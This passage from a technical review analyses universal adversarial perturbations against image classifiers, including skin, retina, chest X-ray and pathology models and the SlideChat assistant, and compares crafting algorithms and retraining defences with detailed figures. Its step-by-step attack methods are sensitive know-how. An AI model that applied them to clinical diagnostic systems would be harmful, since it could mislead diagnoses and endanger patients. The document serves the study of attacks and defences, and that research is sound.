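VGG-16 assigned most perturbed skin images to benign keratosis under the L2 norm, and its fooling rate of 87.6% was close to the estimated maximum of 88.9% for that class. Inception V3 assigned most of them to actinic keratosis or dermatofibroma, two rare classes with higher maximums, and reached 92.2%. Part of the difference between the two networks therefore comes from which classes they assigned most images to.

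Hirano and colleagues describe VGG-16 and VGG-19 as relatively robust and link this to their smaller depth. The chest results are poor evidence of robustness, because a classifier that gives every patient the same diagnosis is useless even though its fooling rate is only 50%.

They also suggest that actinic keratosis and dermatofibroma dominate because they are rare, since the algorithm can fool more images by sending them to a rare class. This fits how the loop works. Once v sends every image to class k, only the images that belonged to k beforehand still produce steps, and those steps push away from k. If k is rare, few images produce these steps. But rarity does not explain why benign keratosis, which is more than three times as common as actinic keratosis, dominated for VGG-16, or why the balanced retinal data have dominant classes.

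### COVID-19 networks as a test of the ceiling

A study by the same group shows the effect of class proportions more clearly. In *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020) attacked a small and a large version of COVID-Net, an open-source network that classifies chest X-rays as normal, COVID-19 or other pneumonia. They made the perturbations from 13,569 training images, with relative sizes of 1% and 2%. Only 1.1% of the training images show COVID-19, compared with 13.4% of the test images (31 of 231).

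At 2%, both networks assigned almost all images to COVID-19. If they had assigned every image to it, the ceilings estimated from the correct labels would be 98.9% on the training images and 86.6% on the test images. The reported rates come close to this:

| Network, size | Training, L2 | Test, L2 | Training, L∞ | Test, L∞ | Random control, test, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 1% | 61.4% | 58.0% | 70.8% | 64.9% | 0.4% |
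| Large, 1% | 90.0% | 81.0% | 84.8% | 77.1% | 3.9% |
| Small, 2% | 98.5% | 87.4% | 98.5% | 87.4% | 16.0% |
| Large, 2% | 97.4% | 85.7% | 97.4% | 85.7% | 22.1% |

The small network's 87.4% is slightly above the estimate because the exact ceiling depends on the network's predictions, and it may have assigned 29 test images to COVID-19 before the attack instead of 31. The rates at 2% are identical under both norms, as expected if both perturbations send essentially every image to the same class.

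Hirano and colleagues attribute the higher rates on the training images to having crafted the perturbations from those images. At 2%, however, the gap of about 11 points is nearly the same as the gap between the two ceilings, so the different shares of COVID-19 images can account for almost all of it without any overfitting.

They also define the fooling rate unusually, as the share of images that the network does not assign to the correct class, which is an error rate. At 1%, the random control for the small network is 0.4%, but the network's accuracy of 92.6% means that it misclassifies 7.4% of the test images without any attack. Under their definition, random noise would have to correct nearly all of those errors, so the published numbers make more sense as the usual fooling rate.

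The COVID-19 study concludes that these networks are more vulnerable than VGG and ResNet networks for natural images, which needed perturbations of 5% or more for success rates above 80%. It suggests that X-rays look so similar that many may lie near decision boundaries. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, also note that anatomy looks much the same from person to person, which attacks can exploit. Random controls at 2% had success rates between 13.4% and 22.1% on the test images, which supports the idea that COVID-Net's predictions are fragile. Its training is another possible cause, because it gave extra weight to errors on the rare COVID-19 images and may have made that class's score especially sensitive to small changes.

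### Targeted rates and their baselines

For the targeted attack, the 2021 study chose the most serious diagnosis and a benign or normal class as the targets in each task. The L2 perturbations had a relative size of 2% for skin and chest images and 6% for retina images. The table gives the targeted success rates on the test images in per cent, with random controls in brackets.

| Network | Melanoma | Neovascularisation | Pneumonia | Naevus | Normal retina | Normal chest |
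|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 94.4 (12.2) | 95.9 (24.8) | 93.3 (47.2) | 93.3 (65.6) | 84.1 (25.7) | 96.1 (52.8) |
| VGG-16 | 40.4 (8.3) | 97.7 (24.9) | 95.0 (49.8) | 89.6 (71.7) | 32.4 (25.4) | 95.6 (50.2) |
| VGG-19 | 64.6 (8.7) | 97.5 (24.9) | 95.2 (48.3) | 91.6 (72.1) | 41.2 (25.9) | 97.6 (51.7) |
| ResNet-50 | 92.4 (11.8) | 98.5 (24.5) | 95.2 (46.5) | 97.9 (66.5) | 84.9 (25.8) | 95.7 (53.5) |
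| Inception ResNet V2 | 97.3 (16.1) | 96.2 (24.7) | 93.9 (46.9) | 92.4 (61.0) | 84.5 (25.6) | 98.3 (53.1) |
| DenseNet-121 | 90.5 (13.4) | 88.1 (24.7) | 92.0 (48.1) | 92.1 (65.2) | 41.8 (25.3) | 94.8 (51.9) |
| DenseNet-169 | 92.9 (12.2) | 92.7 (24.2) | 93.1 (48.0) | 92.9 (65.8) | 41.7 (25.0) | 95.7 (52.0) |

On Inception V3, the rates for naevus and melanoma are almost the same, at 93.3% and 94.4%. But with random noise, the model classifies 65.6% of the images as naevus and only 12.2% as melanoma, so the attack adds 28 percentage points for naevus and 82 for melanoma.

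Let s be the targeted success rate and b the random control. The share of images outside the target class that the perturbation brought into it is then at least about

(s − b) / (1 − b)

For Inception V3, this gives 81% for naevus and 94% for melanoma. For VGG-16, it gives 63% for naevus, although the raw rate is close to 90%, and only 35% for melanoma.

The correction matters most when the target class is normal retina. On VGG-16, the rate of 32.4% is only 7 points above the control, so the attack may have moved as few as 9% of the other scans into the normal class. The corresponding figure is 21% to 22% on VGG-19 and both DenseNets, and about 79% on the other three networks. Neovascularisation is an easy target on all seven, at 84% or more. On four of the networks, it was therefore much easier at this perturbation size to make healthy eyes look diseased than to hide disease.

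Hirano and colleagues' conclusion that vulnerability depends very little on the architecture holds for the targeted attack on chest X-rays, which had success rates of 92% to 98% on every network, but not for the targeted attacks on melanoma and normal retina. The two VGG networks were no harder to attack on chest X-rays than the others, even with perturbations half as large as in the untargeted experiment, which further weakens the case that they are more robust.

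Average success rates can also hide which patients an attack affects. In the COVID-19 study, an L∞ perturbation of 1% aimed at the normal class had a success rate of 64.9% on the small network, compared with 45.9% for random noise. With this perturbation, the network classified about half of the other-pneumonia images as normal but still recognised almost all the COVID-19 images. At 2%, the success rate was 96.1%, and the network classified nearly all the COVID-19 images as normal too.

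### Perturbations computed from ordinary photographs

Hospitals keep most medical images private, so an attacker may struggle to collect the thousands of images the attack needs. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, tested whether the attacker can use ordinary photographs instead. They reasoned that a network pretrained on ImageNet changes little during fine-tuning, so it may still respond to photographs much as it does to medical images.

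They drew 100,000 random images from the ImageNet training set and, in separate runs, 100,000 from Open Images, another public photo collection. They ran one pass of the loop over each set, after converting the photographs to grey for the retinal and chest networks. The photographs served only to craft the perturbations, and the test images were medical as before. The size was 4% in L2 for skin and chest. For retina it was 8% in L∞, or about 20 levels per pixel value, twice the usual limit. These are the approximate untargeted fooling rates:

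| Network | Skin, 4% | Retina, 8% | Chest, 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 80% | 40–60% | 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 70% | 60–70% | 50% |
| VGG-16 | 30–50% | 60–70% | 50% |

All these rates are clearly higher than those of random noise but lower than those of perturbations crafted from the medical training images. The choice of photo collection made little difference in most cases, but on the retinal Inception V3, ImageNet photographs gave rates of about 60% and Open Images about 40%.

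The fooling rates on chest X-rays are as high as a perturbation can reach by sending every image to one class. Perturbations built from photographs made all three networks classify most X-rays as normal, whereas those built from medical images had made Inception V3 swap the two classes. Minagi and colleagues attribute this to the chest networks classifying about 80% of the photographs as pneumonia. A perturbation that sends every image to the normal class therefore fools the networks on about 80% of the photographs used to build it, and also moving the remaining 20% to the pneumonia class would add little. On the test X-rays, which are split evenly between the classes, the same perturbation fools the networks on only half.

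The dominant classes also changed between the two studies. In 2021, the L2 perturbation crafted from medical images for the skin version of Inception V3 led mostly to actinic keratosis and dermatofibroma. In 2022, Minagi and colleagues report melanoma and benign keratosis as the dominant classes for the same architecture and kind of crafting image, and do not discuss the change. Melanoma and benign keratosis are the most common classes after naevus, so this result fits poorly with the explanation that rare classes dominate.

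### Targeted attacks from photographs

The targeted attack worked better than the untargeted one in most cases. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent with ImageNet photographs, then with Open Images, with the random control in brackets.

| Target class | Inception V3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naevus | 98.8 / 99.1 (64.1) | 96.2 / 94.5 (70.2) | 86.6 / 86.9 (73.3) |
| Melanoma | 97.1 / 96.6 (14.5) | 96.0 / 94.5 (11.8) | 10.5 / 10.4 (8.8) |
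| Normal retina | 98.2 / 99.4 (27.6) | 99.7 / 99.8 (29.3) | 92.3 / 94.0 (26.5) |
| Neovascularisation | 99.2 / 99.3 (26.5) | 35.5 / 48.3 (26.1) | 98.3 / 96.2 (25.4) |
| Normal chest | 97.6 / 97.0 (55.7) | 100 / 99.8 (54.4) | 95.7 / 94.3 (54.8) |
| Pneumonia | 60.0 / 62.8 (45.0) | 75.3 / 79.8 (46.1) | 72.3 / 68.0 (44.1) |

At the same sizes, perturbations crafted from medical images had success rates between 97.1% and 99.9% for every target and network, so the low values in the table are due to the photographs and not to the target class alone. The perturbations crafted from photographs failed almost completely for melanoma on VGG-16 (ResNet-50 in the paper's text, but VGG-16 in its table). They failed partially for neovascularisation on ResNet-50 and for pneumonia on all three networks.

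For pneumonia, Minagi and colleagues' explanation is again that the networks already assign 80% of the photographs to that class. The targeted loop skips those photographs, so at most about 20,000 of the 100,000 can contribute a step. A rough calculation supports this explanation. Each step had a length of 0.0005, and if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the size limit for chest images corresponds to a norm of about 6.4. Reaching that limit takes at least 12,800 accepted steps, even if they all point in the same direction. The perturbation may therefore never have reached its permitted size.

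They apply the same argument to normal retina, another class that the networks often assign to photographs. The argument does not fit that class, because the attack on normal retina succeeded on 92% to 99.8% of the scans. The failure on the retinal task was with neovascularisation on ResNet-50, and it remains unexplained.

An attacker who uses photographs still needs the network's weights to compute gradients. Minagi and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker could get them, because developers often publish medical networks and hospitals may share trained networks when they cannot share patient data. The attack in Koga and Takemoto's *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (2021) uses only the network's outputs.

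### Does pretraining on ImageNet cause the weakness?

To test the role of transfer learning, Minagi and colleagues trained Inception V3 on each medical dataset from random initial weights, for 300 epochs instead of 50. Accuracy was about the same as with pretraining for retina images (95.3%) and chest images (97.8%), but lower for skin images (79.2% compared with 87.7%). They then attacked these networks with perturbations twice as large as before.

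| Source of the perturbation | Skin, 8% | Retina, 16% | Chest, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training images | 92.7% | 74.5% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 50.0% | 75.3% | 22.2% |
| Random control | 7.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% |

Perturbations built from photographs fooled the skin network without ImageNet pretraining 50.0% of the time, compared with about 80% for the pretrained network with perturbations half the size. For the chest network, the rate fell from about 50% with pretraining to 22.2% without it. Larger perturbations should have made the attack easier, so these drops are good evidence that ImageNet pretraining helps perturbations from photographs carry over to medical images. Pretraining is not the only cause, since the rates without it are still far above those of the random controls.

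The retinal result is weak evidence about the effect of pretraining, because a perturbation size of 16% in L∞ allows changes of about 40 levels per pixel and both rates are close to the 75% ceiling. A difference might have appeared with a smaller perturbation.

Training the skin network from random weights did not protect it against perturbations built from medical images, which still fooled it on 92.7% of the test images. The chest network's fooling rate was 45.9%, lower than the 81.7% for the pretrained network but close to the rate reached when the network assigns every image to one class. Minagi and colleagues trained only one network per task from random weights, so chance differences between training runs could also have affected these rates.

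They suggest a different remedy: pretraining on a large number of unlabelled medical images instead of photographs. They did not test it.

### Pathology models in 2025 and 2026

Developers of pathology software now pretrain their models similarly. They train large vision transformers on millions of unlabelled tissue images and use them as foundation models, which convert an image into a list of features. A small linear classifier then computes the diagnosis from these features. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* that these models are also vulnerable to universal perturbations.

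Their procedure processes the crafting images in batches of five and changes one shared pattern to make the features of the perturbed images as different as possible from those of the originals. It does not add up DeepFool or fast-gradient-sign steps from single images. The pattern can change each pixel value by up to 20 levels. Crafting it from 900 images, 100 from each of nine tissue classes, took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. Using all 100,000 available images did not noticeably improve the attack.

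They tested the pattern on 7,180 image patches from 50 patients who had contributed no training images. It reduced the accuracy of UNI2-h, the model they had used to compute it, from 97.37% to 12.27%. Random noise within the same limit had a negligible effect. These accuracies are not directly comparable with the 2021 fooling rates, but a drop of 85 percentage points means the fooling rate must be at least 85%.

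Wang and colleagues also compared the universal perturbation with less general attacks on UNI2-h. When they optimised a separate perturbation for each image patch, accuracy fell to zero on those patches but was 95.00% when the same perturbations were applied to new ones. A single perturbation for all patches of one tissue class reduced accuracy on that class to 1.42% on the images used to make it and 29.80% on new images. With the universal perturbation, accuracy was almost the same on the original images (14.10%) and new ones (12.27%).

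They report that the universal pattern has no consistent dominant class and spreads the classifier's probabilities more evenly over the wrong classes. This differs from the results on skin, retina and chest networks, perhaps because their procedure works on features rather than class scores. However, they also observed that the perturbed images' features collapse into a tight cluster. A linear classifier would normally give similar answers for such features, and the average probabilities do not show how often each class has the highest probability.

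The journal version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), adds a baseline that uses the fast gradient sign method. This baseline reduced UNI2-h's accuracy to 67.2%, compared with 12.3% for the paper's own procedure. From the description, the baseline does not appear to use the outer loop that accumulates many steps, so it does not show how Hirano and Takemoto's method would perform on these models.

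Pathologists diagnose from whole slides, which contain many patches, so Wang and colleagues also added a universal pattern to every patch of a slide. They then asked diagnostic questions about the slide to SlideChat, an assistant that combines an image encoder with a language model. They had computed the pattern on that same encoder. Accuracy on oestrogen-receptor status, which guides breast cancer treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Accuracy over all diagnostic tasks fell from 54.2% to 49.1%, a much smaller loss than on single patches, though SlideChat was wrong on nearly half the questions even before the attack.

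## Procedures that average the loss gradient over many images

The loops above visit one image at a time and add a step chosen for that image alone. Steps from different images can cancel, and the order of the images affects the result. Later white-box procedures keep the budget and the repeated passes over the crafting set, but change how each image contributes to v. Fast-UAP still adds one step per image and changes only how that step is chosen. The other procedures in this section replace the single-image attack with the gradient of a loss averaged over many images.

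### Choosing steps that point the same way

DeepFool looks for the shortest step that takes xᵢ + v across a boundary, whichever way that step points. Dai and Shu (2019), in *Fast-UAP*, argue that this slows the loop down, because a step that points against v shortens the sum. If θ is the angle between v and the step Δv, the norm of the sum is

‖v + Δv‖₂ = √(‖v‖₂² + ‖Δv‖₂² + 2‖v‖₂‖Δv‖₂ cos θ)

Fast-UAP therefore considers all steps that change the label of xᵢ + v and chooses the one with the largest cosine similarity to v, rather than the shortest. The first step has no v to align with, so Fast-UAP uses the shortest one.

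Suppose v = (3, 0) and either of two steps would change the label of the next image: (−0.6, 0.8), with length 1, or (1.6, 1.2), with length 2. Their cosines with v are −0.6 and 0.8. The original loop adds the shorter step and gets (2.4, 0.8), so the norm falls from 3 to about 2.5. Fast-UAP adds the step with the larger cosine and gets (4.6, 1.2), with a norm of about 4.8.

As printed, the rule puts no limit on the length of the step. If a longer copy of v would fool the classifier on the image, the rule will always choose to lengthen v, because that step has a cosine of 1, the highest possible value. The pseudocode also gives no method for solving the maximisation. A workable version would compute DeepFool's step towards each rival class, as DeepFool already does, and choose the one with the highest cosine, but this is a guess about the implementation.

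Dai and Shu ran both loops on seven ImageNet networks with 10,000 crafting images and an L∞ budget of 10. (They rejected an L2 budget because it caused visible colour shifts.) They let each run continue until the fooling rate stopped rising, and measured these rates on the 50,000 validation images:

| Network | Original loop | Fast-UAP |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 81.5% | 90.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.0% | 94.9% |
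| VGG-16 | 77.3% | 84.5% |
| VGG-19 | 76.1% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 83.8% | 90.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.9% | 80.9% |

The average gain is 6.6 percentage points. The 9% improvement usually quoted for this method is an average over all 49 pairs of networks, 42 of which measure transfer. Fast-UAP also reached a 60% fooling rate on DenseNet-121 in about 1,500 seconds, compared with 5,100 for the original loop. On ResNet-50, it needed about 2,500 images to reach the same rate, while the original loop needed 6,500.

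The argument about length explains the speed better than it explains the higher final rates, since both loops had the same budget and ran until they stopped improving. Dai and Shu leave the cause of the higher rates to future work. Aligned steps may keep moving images towards the same dominant classes, so fewer steps undo each other.

### Maximising an average loss

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, change the objective itself. Instead of looking for a step that fools each image in turn, they look for the v that makes the network's average loss over the crafting set as large as possible:

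maximise (1/m) Σ J(xᵢ + v, yᵢ) subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

Here m is the number of crafting images and yᵢ is the label of xᵢ. The procedure splits X into batches. For each batch B it computes the average gradient and moves v along its sign, then projects:

g = (1/|B|) Σ ∇J(x + v, y), summed over the images x in B

v ← P(v + ε · sign(g))

With one image per batch, this procedure is the fast gradient sign method applied at x + v, followed by projection. Unlike the earlier loop with sign steps, it averages the gradients before taking the sign, and it does not skip fooled images or reject unsuccessful steps. Graphics cards process a whole batch in parallel, so an update is much faster than running DeepFool on each image.

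Other ways of using the average gradient can work as well as taking its sign. Shafahi and colleagues compared four methods on a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8. Using the sign reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 13.8%. Momentum, which adds part of the previous updates to each new one, reduced it to 13.1%, and Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient entry by its recent size, reduced it to 13.3%. The plain gradient reduced it only to 42.6%.

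They point out that stochastic gradient methods, unlike the DeepFool-based loop, are guaranteed to converge when the step length shrinks over time. That advantage is partly theoretical, because their ImageNet runs used sign steps of a fixed length, each changing every pixel value by one level.

### Why they cap the loss

The usual loss, J(x, y) = −log p_y, has no upper limit, because the probability p_y can be arbitrarily close to zero. In principle, a perturbation could maximise the average by driving the loss on one image towards infinity while leaving all the others correctly classified. Shafahi and colleagues therefore replace each image's loss with

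min(J(x, y), β)

Once an image's loss passes β, its capped loss is constant and has zero gradient, so the image adds nothing to the average gradient until its loss falls below β again. The attack on Inception V3 was more successful with β = 9 than with no cap.

A loss of 9 corresponds to a probability of e⁻⁹, or about 0.00012. With 1,000 classes, the network's top choice must have a probability of at least 0.001, which corresponds to a loss of at most about 6.9. So any image that reaches the cap no longer receives the label y. The DeepFool-based loop drops an image as soon as its label changes. The capped average continues to use the image's gradient until its loss reaches the cap, which may give v some margin on new images.

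### The sign of an average and the sum of signs

Averaging the gradients before taking the sign can change a pixel value in the opposite direction from taking the signs first. Suppose three images have the gradients (4, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, −1) for two pixel values. Their average is (0.67, −1), which has the signs (+, −). Taking the signs first gives (+1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, −1), which add up to (−1, −3), with the signs (−, −).

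The table gives the approximate change in each image's loss for a step of length 1 in either direction.

| Image | Gradient | Change for (+1, −1) | Change for (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, −1) | +5 | −3 |
| Second | (−1, −1) | 0 | +2 |
| Third | (−1, −1) | 0 | +2 |
| Total | (2, −3) | +5 | +1 |

The sign of the average gradient raises the total loss five times as much as the sign of the summed signs, but all of the increase comes from the first image. The sign of the summed signs raises the loss on two images and lowers it on one. Averaging the gradients can therefore let one image with a large gradient determine the update for a whole batch, while summing their signs gives every image equal weight. The fooling rate also weights every image equally, so the direction that raises the average loss most may not fool the most images.

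For a network with linear scores, the formula from the targeted attack shows that the gradient of −log p_y is proportional to 1 − p_y. An image whose label has a probability of 0.999 therefore contributes about a thousandth as much to the average gradient as an otherwise comparable image whose label's probability has dropped to 0.001. As a result, the average depends mostly on images that the attack has already fooled rather than on the confidently classified images that it still has to fool. The single-image sign method does not have this problem, because it discards the size of the gradient.

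The cap partly corrects the imbalance. If the loss on the first image in the example exceeds the cap, that image's gradient becomes zero, the average changes to (−0.67, −0.67), and the update raises the loss on the other two images. But an image whose label has a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, which is still below the cap, so it keeps its full influence.

### Accuracy and running time

Shafahi and colleagues compared their method with the original code for the DeepFool-based loop. Both methods made ten passes over the same 5,000 ImageNet training images with an L∞ budget of 10. The table gives accuracy on the validation images, not fooling rates. Inception V1 is another name for GoogLeNet.

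| | Inception V1 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy, DeepFool-based loop | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy, averaged gradient | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time, DeepFool-based loop | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time, averaged gradient | 482 s | 953 s |

The averaged gradient lowered accuracy by 50 points on Inception V1 and 48 on VGG-16, compared with 29 and 35 for the original loop. It also ran about 20 times faster on Inception V1 and 6 times faster on VGG-16. The fooling rate cannot be smaller than the loss of accuracy, so it was at least 50% and 48%. More passes of the original loop might have narrowed the gap, but it had already taken far longer.

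The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the original loop reduced accuracy to 20.0% and the averaged gradient reduced it to 13.9%. On MNIST, with a much larger budget of 76.5 levels, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%.

### Gradient aggregation

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, call the method of Shafahi and colleagues stochastic projected gradient descent, although it climbs the loss. They observe that the problem with signs comes back between batches, because the method takes a sign after each one. In their example, two successive batches have these average gradients for four pixel values:

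- (−0.01, 0.10, 0.05, 0.70)
- (1.00, 0.02, 0.30, −0.01)

The two sign steps add up to (0, 2, 2, 0), so the first and last pixel values end where they started, even though each had by far the largest gradient in one of the batches. Adding the gradients first gives (0.99, 0.12, 0.35, 0.69), and a single sign step then raises all four pixel values.

Larger batches make the gradients more stable and need fewer signs. But Liu and colleagues expect very large batches to lead to perturbations that work well only on the crafting images, as researchers have found when training networks. In their tests the fooling rate, averaged over attacks on five networks, did rise with batch size at first and then fall. Their method tries to get the benefits of both sizes:

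1. Take a large batch of 250 images and make a temporary copy of v.
2. Draw a few images from the batch (one, two or ten, depending on the network) and compute their average gradient at the temporary copy.
3. Add this gradient to a running sum, and move the temporary copy by one sign step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the procedure has used each image two or four times on average.
5. Discard the temporary copy, and move v by one step along the sign of the running sum.

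The temporary copy serves only to collect gradients at several points near v. To check that the benefit doesn't come just from computing more gradients, Liu and colleagues also ran a version that keeps the temporary copy as the new v, and it performed much worse.

With 10,000 crafting images and the usual budget of 10/255, aggregation raised the white-box fooling rate from 93.5% to 98.0% on VGG-16, from 92.9% to 97.4% on VGG-19 and from 90.8% to 93.2% on ResNet-152. It added 1.3 points on AlexNet and nothing on GoogLeNet. The average over the five networks rose from 92.8% to 95.3%.

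However, Liu and colleagues achieved nearly as much with less computation by adding momentum to the simpler method, which brought the average to 95.2%. Momentum also adds up gradients from several batches before the procedure takes the sign, which would explain the similar result. Aggregation and momentum together reached 95.9%. The case for aggregation is stronger with only 500 crafting images, where it raised the average from 63.0% to 78.6% without momentum.

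### Dynamic maximin optimisation

All of these procedures attack one fixed network. In their 2025 paper on dynamic maximin optimisation, Zhang and colleagues instead craft v against altered copies of the network and altered images, which they choose to make the attack harder. For every batch, the procedure does the following:

1. It copies the network and changes the copy's weights in ten small steps that lower the loss on the clean images, staying within a distance ρ of the original weights.
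2. It changes the images in ten steps that lower their loss on the altered copy, with each image staying within an L2 distance r of the original.
3. It adds v to the altered images, computes the average loss gradient on the altered copy, and updates v with Adam.
4. It clips v to the budget and discards the altered network and images.

Steps 1 and 2 minimise the loss and step 3 maximises it, which gives the method its name. After the first two steps, the network assigns the original labels with more confidence, so v has to overcome a larger margin. The attacker alters only a private copy, and the final test uses the original network and unaltered images.

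The distances ρ and r grow by equal increments with each pass. Over 20 passes, the first uses a twentieth of the maximum distance and the last uses all of it. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked better than using the full distances from the start. They also found that the order of the first two steps matters, since alternating between single changes to the weights and to the images gave consistently worse results. They attribute this to fitting the weights to images that no longer look natural.

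AT-UAP, which Li and colleagues published in 2022, already used the second step on its own, altering the images in this way but keeping the network fixed.

### Five methods under the same conditions

Zhang and colleagues ran the main methods themselves under the usual ImageNet protocol, with an L∞ budget of 10/255 and either 10,000 or 500 images for crafting the perturbation. These measurements are a better basis for comparison than a separate table in the same paper, which copies most of the rival methods' rates from the original publications. Each cell gives the white-box fooling rate in per cent with 10,000 crafting images, then with 500.

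| Network | DeepFool-based loop | Stochastic projected gradient descent | AT-UAP | Gradient aggregation | Dynamic maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 84.28 / 48.67 | 96.30 / 89.20 | 96.74 / 93.80 | 96.99 / 94.91 | 97.19 / 96.13 |
| GoogLeNet | 55.01 / 15.91 | 86.09 / 55.35 | 92.55 / 80.63 | 88.46 / 68.10 | 93.28 / 88.07 |
| VGG-16 | 75.36 / 26.67 | 92.81 / 73.10 | 96.68 / 90.13 | 97.83 / 92.64 | 98.43 / 96.78 |
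| VGG-19 | 74.77 / 26.09 | 92.90 / 65.49 | 95.47 / 88.02 | 96.56 / 90.88 | 97.81 / 96.55 |
| ResNet-152 | 57.36 / 17.97 | 90.33 / 18.87 | 92.07 / 80.49 | 92.86 / 43.01 | 92.90 / 83.92 |
| **Average** | **69.4 / 27.1** | **91.7 / 60.4** | **94.7 / 86.6** | **94.5 / 77.9** | **95.9 / 92.3** |

With 10,000 images, switching to an averaged loss raised the average 22 percentage points above that of the DeepFool-based loop, and later changes have added about four more. On AlexNet the four newer methods are within one point of each other, and on ResNet-152 dynamic maximin optimisation leads aggregation by 0.04 points, or 20 images out of 50,000. The average of 95.9% also equals the one Liu and colleagues had already published for aggregation with momentum, which is missing from this white-box comparison.

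The methods differ much more with 500 images. Compared with 10,000 images, the average fooling rate falls by less than four points for dynamic maximin optimisation and by 31 points for stochastic projected gradient descent. The abstract of the 2025 paper reports a 12.1-point advantage over gradient aggregation in this setting, but that average includes transfer to other networks. In the white-box results alone, the advantage is 14.4 points over aggregation and 5.7 over AT-UAP.

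### How much the settings explain

Part of the gap at 500 images may come from the small number of updates. The 2025 experiments used batches of 125 images and 20 passes, which gives 1,600 updates of v for 10,000 images. If the settings stayed the same for 500 images, stochastic projected gradient descent made only 80. Shafahi and colleagues had avoided this by making 100 passes over sets of 500 images and only ten over the largest sets. More passes over the 500 images would show whether the simple method needs more images or only more updates.

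The optimiser differs too, since AT-UAP and dynamic maximin optimisation use Adam while the other two gradient methods use sign steps. Zhang and colleagues report one experiment that helps to separate the effects. They crafted a single perturbation from 500 images against AlexNet and VGG-16 together, by averaging the two networks' losses:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic projected gradient descent | 52.3% | 58.5% |
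| The same with momentum | 72.4% | 86.1% |
| AT-UAP | 80.4% | 92.1% |
| Gradient aggregation | 82.3% | 90.7% |
| Dynamic maximin | 91.4% | 92.8% |

Adding only momentum to plain sign steps raised the fooling rate by 20 points on AlexNet and 28 on VGG-16. That is about half of the gap between plain sign steps and the best method on AlexNet, and most of it on VGG-16. Altering the network and the images therefore seems to help too, but comparing the best method with plain sign steps overstates how much.

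Better results also take more computing time. On VGG-16, stochastic projected gradient descent took 28 minutes, AT-UAP 73, aggregation 89 and dynamic maximin optimisation 141. Zhang and colleagues consider the extra time negligible because the attacker computes the perturbation only once. That is reasonable for an attacker with few images, but with 10,000 images, five times the computation raised the fooling rate by only 5.6 points on VGG-16 and less than one on AlexNet.

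The loss function also varies between papers. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, tested several within the same training framework, with an L∞ budget of 10. A simple loss based on the cosine between the network's scores for the original and perturbed images gave the highest overall fooling rates in untargeted attacks. It made little difference whether they optimised the pattern directly or trained a second network to generate it. Crafting the pattern on photographs from Microsoft COCO worked about as well as crafting it on ImageNet.

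### Averaging over transformations as well

*Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2022) reports fooling rates on Inception V3 of 95.5% for the image-by-image loop and 85.6% for a stochastic gradient method. But the two methods had different goals. The loop only had to fool the network, while the gradient method had to produce a pattern that still works after someone rotates, shifts, shears or rescales it, or changes its brightness and contrast. A sticker on a camera lens, for example, could undergo such changes.

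With an averaged loss, the attacker can easily make v robust to transformations by averaging over random transformations of v as well as over images. Xu and Singh tested patterns under random combinations of these transformations, with rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to two pixels. The loop's pattern fooled only 13.6% of images on average, while the gradient method's pattern fooled 64.8%. When they also made each inner step of the loop robust to the transformations, its pattern fooled 82.3% of images without transformations and 29.0% with them. Both rates were lower than the gradient method's.

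Their own method repeats the averaged sign step on each batch until the pattern withstands enough of the sampled transformations. It reached 91.3% without transformations and 75.3% with them, but took nearly four times as long to run as the simpler gradient method. They also ran it on a vision transformer, where 88.5% of the randomly transformed copies of the pattern fooled the transformer on more than 60% of the test images. Zhang and colleagues had used vision transformers only to craft perturbations for attacks on convolutional networks. These experiments limited the perturbation's L2 norm to 100 on normalised pixel values, so the rates are not directly comparable with those for the usual limit of 10/255.

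## Success against networks retrained on universal perturbations

Nearly all the fooling rates so far come from networks with no defence against universal perturbations. The obvious defence is to add these perturbations to the training images and keep the correct labels, so that the network learns to classify the images despite them. This is a form of adversarial training, which means training on attacked images.

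### Ten perturbations and five epochs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on VGG-F in their 2017 paper:

1. They computed ten universal perturbations for the network.
2. They went through the training images and, with probability 0.5, added one of the ten at random. The other images stayed clean.
3. They trained the network for five more epochs on this mixture.
4. They computed a new universal perturbation against the retrained network, with the usual L∞ budget of 10, and measured its fooling rate on the validation images.

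In step 2 they scaled the pattern v separately for each image x, adding αv, where α is the smallest factor at which v fools the network on x. They found that this led to less overfitting than adding v itself to every image.

Step 4 makes the test fair because the defence consists entirely of the new weights, which a white-box attacker can read as easily as the old ones. Testing with a perturbation from the original pool would only show whether the network had become robust to the ten patterns used throughout retraining. Since a network has many different universal perturbations, robustness to those ten may give little protection against a new one.

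Retraining lowered the fooling rate on VGG-F from 93.7% to 76.2% and slightly raised the error rate on clean images. After a second round, with ten new perturbations and five more epochs, the fooling rate was 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%. The difference between the first two rounds could be chance, but the extra rounds clearly did not add to the benefit. After retraining, VGG-F was about as easy to fool as VGG-16 and VGG-19 are without a defence.
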